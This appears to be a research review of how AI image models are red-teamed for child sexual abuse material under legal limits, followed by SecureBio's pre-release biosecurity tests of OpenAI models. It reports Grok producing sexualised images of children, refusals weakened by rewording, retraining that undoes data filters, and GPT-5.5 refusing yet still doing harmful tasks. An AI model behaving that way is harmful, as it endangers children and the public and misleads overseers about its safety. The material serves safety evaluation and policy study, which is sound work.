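This is good evidence that the fear exists and affects decisions, but not of how common it is. Only eight of the 52 worked at platforms, and not all of those platforms were AI companies. The researchers recruited mainly through existing contacts or public channels, and could not get an interview with any firm that sells AI red-teaming. The sample therefore cannot show what share of developers test directly, avoid testing or use substitutes.

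David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming itself but holds back because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky. Thorn relies on partners who have authority to store and review CSAM. Its engineers must wait for those partners to tell them when one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, which slows the work.

*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the Tech Coalition, the technology companies' child-safety association, says that testers may concentrate on content and behaviour they can lawfully test. As noted earlier, Kale and colleagues found that developers reported either using proxy tests or doing no direct testing.

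Companies say more in their public commitments, but these are hard to check. In 2024 Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, were among the companies that adopted Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not detail how. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* states that its information comes from the companies themselves and that Thorn has not audited it. A company's commitment to red-team for CSAM therefore doesn't show whether anyone tested for it directly, and the public has only the company's word that testing took place.

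### The case for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. She argues that the best way to stop a model from making CSAM is to find out how people can manipulate it and then block those methods. In her view, a company cannot do this properly while the law fails to distinguish its testers from offenders. She told Mithani that red-teamers, unlike offenders, now work "with one hand tied behind their backs".

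Her main precedent comes from computer security. Researchers who looked for flaws in other people's systems once risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and some kept quiet about what they found. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under that law. She complains that the change came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and she does not want child safety to wait for a comparable disaster, according to Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026), a summary of her New York Times opinion article.

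The precedent supports her argument about motive, since in both fields a well-meaning tester does the same thing as a criminal. It is less helpful on handling the results, because a security researcher usually ends up with a description of a flaw, which is lawful to keep, while a CSAM tester may end up with an illegal image, possibly of a real child. A promise not to prosecute would have to cover making, storing and destroying such images, and a federal promise would not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges.

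Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the Justice Department could issue a public "comfort letter", or the president could sign an executive order, but that a later administration could cancel either. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A report commissioned under one of those orders had noted the legal barriers to red-teaming for CSAM and called for more research on methods. Companies could instead make private agreements with the Justice Department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work across a whole industry. She therefore prefers a short, narrow law.

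Longpre and colleagues proposed a different kind of safe harbour in 2024, in which AI companies would promise legal protection to outsiders who do good-faith research and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven leading developers assessed offered comprehensive protection. Such a promise would stop a company from suing a researcher but would not prevent criminal prosecution, so an independent CSAM tester would need protection from that as well.

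In April 2026, OpenAI asked for state safe harbours covering safety research, red-teaming, detection, reporting and the preservation of evidence. It also wants federal protection for good-faith red-teaming of image models with the Justice Department. OpenAI would benefit from these protections, though it says they should not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. In the same document, it asks states to make clear that trying to generate CSAM with a prompt is a crime, even if the model refuses. If states adopted that proposal without the safe harbour, testers would be worse off than they are now.

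### Who would use it, and who might abuse it

Some critics doubt that a safe harbour for testers would change the worst companies. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a response to the New York Times article, agrees that the law restricts testing but questions whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wants a much safer model. Britain's scheme has the same weakness because it is voluntary.

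In *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate supports the AI LEAD Act, a bill it says would give companies an incentive to build in safety from the start. The group argues that companies test more carefully when they can be held responsible for negligent design. Stronger liability could coexist with a safe harbour for testing. At present, a company sued for failing to test for CSAM can reply that the test would have been a crime. A safe harbour would remove that excuse, even for companies that never used the safe harbour.

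A more serious risk is that an offender could claim to be a tester when the police found images on his computer. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. An offender at home could not easily meet that condition, but an employee with the same motives could, so a company would also need to supervise its testers and keep records.

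But under her restriction, a charity or university could not use the safe harbour to test a model without the developer's agreement, so the developer would again decide who examined its product. Britain's section 111 avoids this by letting a minister authorise testers, but they have to wait for the government to act.

Legal protection for red-teaming has also faced political opposition. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people on Capitol Hill saw it as a favour to large technology companies, which they thought deserved punishment instead.

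### What Congress has considered

Several bills address related problems. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require independent audits of certain AI systems, along with child safety by design and parental settings. Its stated purposes do not include protecting testers. Without that protection, an auditor who checked directly for CSAM would be subject to the same criminal law as everyone else.

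Other proposals concern the models or the images. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim want to remove CSAM from AI training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. Removing it might make models less likely to produce CSAM but would not show whether it had done so. A House bill to ban AI-produced child pornography had not advanced past introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) lists a Senate bill introduced in July that would stop federal agencies from using certain AI models.

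The most useful model for a testing law may be a bill on cloud storage. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill to protect cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for law enforcement. To qualify, a company would have to meet specific security requirements and have a contract with a law enforcement agency or prosecutor. The bill passed its first chamber in May 2026, which suggests that legislators will accept immunity for handling these images when the protected group is small and the conditions are strict.

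### Grok and the limits of testing after release

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. On 28 December, Grok generated and posted an image of two young girls in sexualised attire. The Grok account later posted a statement of regret, which gave the girls' estimated ages as 12 to 16 and attributed the image to a failure in safeguards. Grok generated this statement in response to a user's prompt, so it is not reliable evidence of what xAI had found or planned to do.

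Hendrix describes how Reuters journalists watched X for a single ten-minute period and counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people into bikinis. Many of the targets were young women. Grok complied with about one request in five. Outsiders could make this count because users posted their requests publicly, under their own account names. In a private app, the journalists would have seen neither the requests nor the refusals.

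The count shows the fault was easy to trigger, but it covers too short a period to establish how often the fault occurred over the following days. It also does not measure CSAM, because most of the requests seem to have concerned adults, and an image of a child in a bikini may be sexualised without meeting the federal definition.

xAI answered Reuters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", which disputed the coverage in general without giving any reason to doubt the figures. Musk reportedly posted laughing emojis in response to some of the edited images. French ministers referred the content to prosecutors, and Indian officials ordered X to take corrective action.

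Pfefferkorn used the episode to argue for a safe harbour, but the law did not prevent xAI from finding most of this fault. Before release, testers could have asked Grok to change the clothes in photographs of consenting adults. This would have shown whether the system undressed real people on request, without breaking any law on CSAM. They could also have used ordinary family photographs, with no sexual request, to check whether the system recognised a child in a picture. If it did not, xAI would have known that any rule protecting children was unreliable. Only the last step, asking for a sexualised image of a child, would have been legally dangerous.

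Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that months before Grok's failure, Business Insider had interviewed about a dozen people who worked on training xAI's chatbot and had seen many requests for AI-generated CSAM. This makes it harder to blame the failure on a lack of information. A safe harbour would help companies that want to test the last step, but Grok's case suggests that some companies also need a reason to take the earlier steps.

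### Germany and the European Union

A ban on AI-generated CSAM has applied in the European Union since 2 December 2026. It is unclear whether EU law protects someone who makes an image in good faith to test a model. Such a tester would face national criminal law, which EU rules influence. The legal position in Germany shows some of the difficulty.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who commits a crime under German law when a user generates CSAM. Two computer scientists designed technically realistic hypothetical cases, and two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars led the legal analysis. They found that the user is generally the main offender. The person responsible for the model, who might be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative, can also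 be liable for assisting. The company itself cannot be criminally liable, because German criminal law applies only to individuals.

Liability depends mainly on whether the person acted deliberately, which includes knowingly accepting that the offence might happen. This is a problem for testers, because a red-teamer who asks for an illegal image does so on purpose. Testing could also be a problem for developers, because if a developer found a fault and released the model anyway, it would have created evidence of what it knew. A developer that never tested could more easily claim ignorance.

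How well a developer moderates content can also affect its liability, so it has a legal reason to want proof that its filters work. The most direct way to get that proof would be to ask the model for images that German law forbids anyone to make.

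## Tests that stand in for child abuse imagery without producing it

Testers who are not allowed to generate CSAM can test something close to it and draw conclusions about CSAM from the result. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* calls such methods "indirect and imperfect". Their usefulness depends on how closely the substitute resembles CSAM.

### Who may handle the real material

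Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do with CSAM, mainly from an American point of view:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can legally access CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| Can access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can train a model on CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| Can generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

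A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a company recognise a known abuse image without keeping a copy. The asterisks mark narrow exceptions. For example, the law may let a company convert CSAM found on its own platform into lists of numbers that summarise each image, and train a detector on those. To access the images directly, the company would have to work with the police or a hotline such as NCMEC or the IWF.

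Hotlines can hold child abuse images and give other organisations limited, secure access to them for building detection tools, but they aren't allowed to test whether a model can produce new ones. Only law enforcement may do that, which excludes the companies that understand the models best, and Kale and colleagues note that police forces may lack the money or technical expertise. Britain's testing defence would let authorised testers generate images too, once ministers make the regulations.

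### Four substitutes

The most studied substitute is the proxy concept. A tester might check whether a model can combine a child with a pair of glasses, instead of a child with sexual content. This measures how well the model can combine two things, or how well a defence prevents it from doing so. It doesn't measure anything about sexual content, so the tester has to argue that the two cases are alike.

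A tester can also check the components separately, by asking for ordinary pictures of children and for lawful sexual images of adults. If the model can't produce one of these, it should struggle to combine them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier model whose developers removed all images of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person. Few customers would want such a model, though, and less drastic filtering is less reliable. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed the images that a detector scored as most sexual, but other researchers later found that the model could still produce explicit content. A model that can produce both components may or may not be able to combine them, so this check can raise a concern but can't confirm it.

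Testers can also check refusals without producing an image. They disconnect the image generator, send requests to the filter that reads them and count how many it blocks. This safeguard test does not measure what the model would produce if a request got through, and it is irrelevant to a downloaded model whose user has removed the filter. Kale and colleagues warn that red-teamers' prompts may not reflect what offenders do. A filter could therefore block every test request and still miss the wording offenders use. Kale and colleagues also warn that most organisations have no access to CSAM for building accurate filters, and that there is no public benchmark for comparing filters.

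Kale and colleagues also propose research into audits that would stop before an image exists. Many image models start from random noise and remove it in steps, so software might be able to recognise what the model is about to produce and halt the process.

Finally, a developer can audit its training data by comparing hashes of the files with hashes of known CSAM. A match is strong evidence that the dataset contains CSAM, and researchers have found such material in datasets behind popular models. An audit with no matches doesn't show that a dataset is free of CSAM, because it misses abuse images that no hotline has yet recorded. Some developers therefore add classifiers, programs that try to recognise new abuse images. Neither method can rule out that a model could generate CSAM by combining what it learned from separate, lawful pictures of children and of adult sexual content.

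### Removing children from the training data

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues used a proxy to test this defence. They chose to filter out children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition included paintings and pictures of only part of a child's body.

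The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned images. Some estimated ages from faces, some answered questions about the picture and some searched the caption for words such as "toddler". The researchers tested them on samples from two public collections, CC3M and LAION-Face. People had already labelled the children in these samples.

The best method on CC3M combined a question-answering model with a caption search and found 93.9% of the child images. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child, so a developer using it would discard much harmless data. On LAION-Face, a different method found 92.4%, but running it on the whole collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400. The CC3M method found 87.3% there. The 94% removal rate that Kale and colleagues give for the experiment is correct only for CC3M.

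Even a high detection rate misses many images. Creţu and colleagues estimated that at least 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M, which originally had about 2.3 million images, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, which had 34.3 million.

They then trained image models using the Stable Diffusion 1 design, which is popular with people who make AI-generated CSAM. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered images, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They trained only the part that turns text into a picture and reused existing components for the rest, as developers commonly do.

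The researchers used "wearing glasses" as a stand-in for "sexually explicit conduct". They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. They left pictures of people with glasses in the training data, just as a developer who filtered out only images of children would leave in adult sexual content.

People recruited online rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each image showed a child wearing glasses. Any rating on the confident side counted as a success. The researchers used the share of successes to calculate how many independent attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success.

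| Model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, with prompts the researchers wrote | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, with prompts improved by software | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then retrained on pictures of children | One more than baseline | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

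Needing 12 attempts means that 22% to 24% of attempts succeeded. An image takes seconds to generate on suitable hardware, so the filter would delay a determined user by a minute or two.

The filter did make the raters much less confident that the models' images showed a child with glasses, by 2.4 points on the scale for CC3M and 2.1 for LAION-Face. The children in the filtered models' images also looked about seven years older on average. A 15-year-old is still a child in law, but some offenders look for particular ages, so the change could make a model less useful to them. The older appearance also makes the success rates for the filtered models less certain, because it is harder to tell whether someone is over 18 when they look 16 than when they look seven.

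Retraining removed most of this protection. The researchers trained the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children, without selecting ones that showed glasses, and the number of attempts fell almost to the baseline. They also adapted models to produce images of a particular child, using public photographs of three child actors. The raters' scores did not differ significantly between filtered and unfiltered models, but with only five raters and ten images per child from each model, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

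A better detector might not solve the problem of retraining. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used the existing model Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they retrained the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. When they repeated the test with the character's name scrambled, in case part of the name gave the model a clue, 85 of 100 did.

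Filtering also changed pictures unrelated to abuse. Children often appear in pictures of playgrounds and mothers, so removing pictures of children means losing some of those too. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at producing playgrounds, and both filtered models made mothers look older.

Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters offer limited protection for models that stay on a company's servers and none for models that people can download. Their conclusion about downloadable models is well supported, since anyone with a downloaded model can retrain it. Their conclusion about models on company servers calls for more caution because they tested filtering on its own, and a company would normally add refusals, output filters and account bans.

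They also expect filtering to work less well for commercial models, which learn from billions of images, because more pictures of children would slip through. They note that fewer attempts were needed with the larger collection, LAION-Face, than with CC3M. But the LAION-Face filter also missed about twice the share of child images, and all the pictures in that collection contain faces, which makes them more suitable. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of size.

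### Combining things the model never saw together

Some of the child images that the filter missed may have shown children wearing glasses, so Creţu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the models combined two separate ideas or learned the combination from those images. A smaller experiment by Kale and colleagues avoids this problem.

Researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained models on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and a varying number, from 64 to 4,000, of non-blonde people with glasses. No training picture showed a blonde person with glasses, yet the models could produce one.

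The combination appeared in about 0.1% of the generated images when there were 750 pictures with glasses, and in 1.5% when there were 1,000. A threshold this sharp offers some hope for data filtering, because a developer might prevent most combinations by keeping a concept below it, without removing every example.

A second version of the experiment weakened that hope. The researchers used black hair instead of blonde, and steered the model towards one feature and then the other while it was making each image. With only 64 pictures of glasses, about 9% of the images showed the combination, and with 250, 27% did. Kale and colleagues explain that ordinary generation measures what a model tends to do, while steering measures what it can do. The hair colour changed along with the method, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

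If a model produces the combination 0.1% of the time in normal use, a tester who generates 100 images that way has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The tester might conclude that the model can't produce the combination, even though it would do so regularly if run differently.

The models were small and produced only low-resolution faces. Kale and colleagues did not establish how the threshold would change in a larger model, so nobody can use their numbers to decide how many pictures a commercial developer may safely leave in its training data.

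### From glasses to the real harm

For a proxy test to predict what would happen with CSAM, several features have to carry over:

- **The training data.** The model should have seen the two parts of the proxy about as often as it saw children and adult sexual content. If glasses are much more common in the data than sexual images, the proxy will be too easy.
- **The size of the change.** Glasses cover a small part of the face. Sexual content involves the whole body and its pose, and a model may find that harder to combine with a child.
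- **The safeguards.** No company blocks requests for children wearing glasses. A proxy can test filtering of the training data, but it cannot test a refusal that only sexual requests would trigger.
- **What counts as success.** Raters can usually see whether someone has glasses on, though even here they sometimes disagreed. Judging whether an image is sexually explicit is harder, and an offender may also care about age, realism or likeness to a particular child.

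Creţu and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. Their images had to show faces, while real CSAM may not, and the people in them wore clothes. They believe glasses capture how CSAM combines two concepts, but they can't confirm this because the experiment would be a crime. A more realistic proxy might also need a larger model, because a small one might fail to combine the concepts even without a filter.

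These gaps matter less when a defence fails the proxy test than when it passes. The filter was meant to stop a model from making CSAM by removing its ability to depict children. If the model can still draw a child with glasses, the filter has failed to do that, regardless of how closely glasses resemble nudity. The result doesn't prove that the model could make CSAM, because sexual content may be harder to add than glasses, but a developer could no longer rely on the filter alone.

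If the model had never drawn a child with glasses, the filter might have worked, the model might have been too weak to combine any concepts, or the testers might have used the wrong prompts. Comparing it with an unfiltered model would help rule out weakness, but it would not show that the defence also holds for sexual content, which the model learned from different pictures and in different quantities. A developer that reports a passed proxy test should therefore name the proxy, say whether an unprotected version of the model failed the same test, and describe how hard the testers tried.

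Creţu and colleagues also doubt that counting attempts can prove a defence strong enough, although one that fails after 12 is clearly too weak. Offenders can share computers and open several accounts, and may be willing to wait days for an image if that seems less risky than obtaining real abuse material.

### The people who look at the images

Proxies also protect testers. Kale and colleagues cite evidence of trauma among content moderators, police officers and people who label data, and expect similar risks for red-teamers. Testers who rate a harmless proxy, such as pictures of glasses, are unlikely to be traumatised.

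The other substitutes offer testers less protection. Checking the sexual component means looking at pornography, and a classifier used in a data audit may flag suspicious images that a person has to confirm. Kale and colleagues list the welfare of moderators among the reasons developers find it hard to remove all CSAM from a dataset.

Software can reduce red-teamers' exposure by writing the prompts, running the tests and blurring the results. It can't replace people entirely, because image models are especially vulnerable to unusual prompts and offenders quickly find new methods that an automated test may not include. It is also unclear how well measures such as blurring protect red-teamers. To find out, researchers would need AI companies and red-teaming firms to cooperate, and these may see little benefit in taking part.

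If direct testing becomes legal in Britain, more people could be exposed to child abuse imagery. AISI is helping the Home Office design the promised safeguards for them.

Even a harmless proxy can raise ethical problems when it involves real children. Creţu and colleagues did not send the images of the three child actors to outside raters, because the children had not consented. They kept the actors' names secret and promised to delete the adapted models. They had taken the photographs from the children's public social media profiles, and later questioned whether posting a picture there counted as consent. They wrote that they would ideally have asked the children and their parents.

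### What Thorn and the AI Security Institute ask of developers

The recommendation to keep children and adult sexual content apart comes from Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies. It divides a developer's duties into three stages:

- **Develop.** Avoid sources of training data that are likely to contain CSAM, remove any that gets in and report confirmed cases. Address the risk of having children and adult sexual content in the same dataset. Test the model repeatedly during development for its ability to produce abusive content.
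- **Deploy.** Release and host models responsibly, and encourage other developers to take responsibility for safety.
- **Maintain.** Keep services from spreading access to harmful tools, fight CSAM on the company's platforms and invest in research.

According to Thorn's *Generative AI Principles*, 11 companies have publicly committed to the principles, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) says that companies could sign up to the principles alone or also to the more detailed recommended measures, and that either way they agreed to share their progress.

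Thorn argues that if developers do not test whether their models can produce abusive content, offenders will. A company can meet this request for testing with a proxy, a refusal check or something weaker, and a technical standard could clarify what it should do. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes such standards, has a working group turning the principles into a recommended practice. The group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design one year of progress*.

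In December 2025 Thorn and AISI published a safety protocol, *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention* (AI-G CSEA is AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse). Thorn (2025) describes it as an expansion of the earlier principles. AISI says it is for developers and the platforms that host their models. It recommends that developers reduce the risk that people can prompt or adapt a model to generate CSAM, and that hosts monitor for misuse, control access and have a process for responding. It also identifies unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data.

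Britain's testing law leaves open what companies do with test results, and AISI intends the protocol to guide them. AISI also accepts that checking a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can run the model on their own computers. That fits Creţu and colleagues' finding that retraining undoes the effect of a filter.

The protocol is guidance. In January 2026 the government faced a parliamentary question about whether it would make the recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the recommendations set out practical steps developers can take. The reply also pointed to existing offences, the Online Safety Act and the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

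Thorn has ties to the companies it advises. It helped write the principles and the protocol, and two of its staff are among the leading researchers on the subject. It also offers companies child-safety testing, and its *Red teaming for AI companies* carries an endorsement from an OpenAI employee. This experience makes its advice more practical, but a test Thorn runs for a client is closer to hired red-teaming than to third-party evaluation, unless Thorn can choose its methods and publish its findings.

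The public can rarely check what companies have done. Kale and colleagues looked for child-safety information in the published documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora video models had sections explicitly discussing child safety and CSAM. Five of the 14, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no such document. The audit measures disclosure, not safety, because the developers may have tested their models and kept the results private.

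## SecureBio's assessments of OpenAI models before release

Biological testers seldom need a stand-in like the pictures of glasses, because a qualified person can generally ask a model about dangerous viruses and mark the answers without committing a crime. In 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this way before OpenAI released them. SecureBio published its own account of each assessment, and OpenAI described the same work in its system cards, so readers can compare the two versions.

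### What OpenAI supplied

From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio (2026) had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (versions saved during development). OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, that these differed slightly from the model customers received and that SecureBio planned to rerun the tests on the final version.

During that week OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks requests for dangerous biology, but the model could still refuse because of its safety training. The assessment was therefore a compromise between a capability test and a safeguard test. Refusals often kept SecureBio from gauging the model's capabilities, and SecureBio couldn't tell whether the filter would have stopped a real customer from getting the answers the model did give.

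For the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI gave CAISI, the US government's testing centre, a checkpoint with reduced refusals that would have helped SecureBio's assessment. SecureBio's policy is to ask for versions without safety training, but its report on GPT-5.5 mentions only two ordinary checkpoints.

SecureBio had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for the version OpenAI expected to launch and for a "railfree" version. A railfree model has no outside filters and no learned refusals, so it shows more of what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, but SecureBio says it kept control of the methods.

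This published summary does not say how long SecureBio had access to GPT-5.6 Sol or whether OpenAI paid for the work. The main text of the GPT-5.5 report does not mention funding either. SecureBio promises to disclose funding, or the lack of it, in every public report, so this information should be in the GPT-5.5 report's appendices and in the longer technical report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

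The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, many of them about why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could be used in medicine or misused, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

OpenAI also runs SecureBio's virology questions itself, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the format. Virologists with doctorates wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

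A harmless question of this type might show a photograph of a loaf with a burnt crust and a damp middle, give the recipe, and list six statements about what went wrong. If three are true, a model that picks only two of them gets no credit.

Guessing rarely works under this marking. A question with six statements has 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of true and false, so a random guess is right 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options. With ten statements, the chance falls to 0.1%.

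All-or-nothing marking also widens the gap between a good score and a moderate one. Suppose that every question had six statements, and that someone judged each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right would be *q*⁶. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to set a human baseline, and they averaged 22.1%, which corresponds to a *q* of about 78%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than twice the virologists' average, but under these simplified assumptions that corresponds to a *q* of about 90%.

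OpenAI compares its models with a virologist at the 80th percentile. It estimates that expert's score at 31%, rounding up the 30.8% scored by the virologist at the 78th percentile. In April it had used 22.1% as the threshold and called it the median, but in July it called the same figure the mean. Its models easily exceeded both thresholds, so the inconsistency did not affect whether they passed.

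When the test came out in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of any model, 43.8%. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 53.5% in SecureBio's strongest reported run. OpenAI got 55.5% in its own run on 350 questions, and does not explain how that set relates to SecureBio's 322. Progress on the test has slowed, even though the best models still get nearly half the questions wrong.

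### The other knowledge tests

SecureBio built two more tests on the same pattern, one for molecular biology and one for a group of human viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Its fourth test, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and graders check them against lists of points that an answer must or must not contain.

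| Test | GPT-5.5, later checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol, best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% |

The first column comes from SecureBio's report and the second from OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's results. The second column may include scores from the railfree version, so the two aren't directly comparable.

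Both organisations put the rise on World-Class Bio at about nine points, rather than the 15 implied by the table, because by July they were using a higher score for GPT-5.5, 59.7%. SecureBio may have taken that score from its planned rerun on the released model, or changed how it ran the test. Using the April report's score instead would overstate the rise by more than half.

SecureBio gives the April score on World-Class Bio as 53.2% ± 0.6%. A margin that small can only reflect variation across repeated runs of the same questions. A different set of 96 questions of the same kind could have moved the score by about ten points either way by chance. This matters a great deal when the score is treated as a measure of specialist knowledge in general, but less when two models are compared on the same questions.

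Refusals make it harder to compare models. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology or molecular biology questions and 4.9% of the World-Class Bio questions, but other models refused far more. SecureBio also calculates a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions a model answered. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets seven of the other ten right, its raw score is 7% and its corrected score is 70%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test, but it refused over 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been the easy ones.

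### Refusals that still helped

SecureBio also gives models tools and asks them to complete tasks as a researcher would. ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a DNA order past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences, and programming a laboratory robot. ABLE divides a protein-design project with both beneficial and harmful uses into nine tasks, from the first plan to the choice of final designs.

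GPT-5.5 did at least as well as its predecessor on all three ABC-Bench tasks and better than the median expert, but it set no records and sometimes made simple coding mistakes. On ABLE it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

In the ABLE planning task, the model declined in every run, but then often offered a supposedly safer alternative that it had researched on the web and that met many of the original task's criteria. In another task, it declined and then did part or all of the work anyway. On the DNA-screening task, it refused wholly or in part 23% of the time, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

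A program that only counted refusals would have recorded these runs as successes for the safety training. SecureBio noticed the problem because the scores on some tasks were higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which would be impossible if the model gave no help in the runs where it refused.

The railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on the screening task. It reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The launch version refused the task, so SecureBio could not have discovered this ability by testing that version alone.

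### What the experts concluded

Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints. They assessed how readily the models answered high-risk questions and how much knowledge the answers showed.

The models usually gave general explanations and withheld practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits the help a novice can get, but an experienced person might still learn which obstacles to work on and how to use design software. The scientists could weaken some refusals by rewording their requests, and some of the "safer" answers still contained information that could be misused.

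The scientists found the models' knowledge impressive on topics the models would discuss. Given a research aim and a set of samples, one checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It also misinterpreted some scientific papers and maintained its interpretation until someone pointed out the mistake. Two of the three scientists could not find the limits of the models' knowledge in their own fields because the models refused too many of their questions.

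SecureBio concluded that the potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It had not systematically tested the safeguards against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals, so it could not say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. OpenAI mentions internal and external jailbreak testing in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, but SecureBio does not appear to have published a report on that model.

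The experts who tested the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol found that it meaningfully helped experts with work that could be misused, although a person still had to supply judgement. After OpenAI released it to a limited group of organisations in June, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards with BioTIER, a collection of prompts that experts have sorted by whether a model should answer them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

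That is the least favourable figure in either assessment, but it should be interpreted with care. SecureBio decided which prompts a model should refuse, and OpenAI may use different criteria. The first customers were also trusted organisations, and SecureBio does not specify in its summary whether they had the same filters as the public later did.

### Which of the promises a reader can check

SecureBio is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum and helped to write AEF-1, the standard it follows. AEF-1 covers five matters: enough access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control of its methods and analysis, clear reporting, and the protection of dangerous or confidential information. The published accounts provide evidence for some of these commitments and SecureBio's additions to them:

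| Commitment | Evidence in the published accounts |
|---|---|
| Name the model versions tested and the dates of access | Versions for both models; dates for GPT-5.5 |
| Ask for a version without safety training | Supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol; none listed for GPT-5.5 |
| Choose its own methods | SecureBio used its own tests, but only its word shows that OpenAI did not influence the choice |
| Publish separately from the developer | Done for both models |
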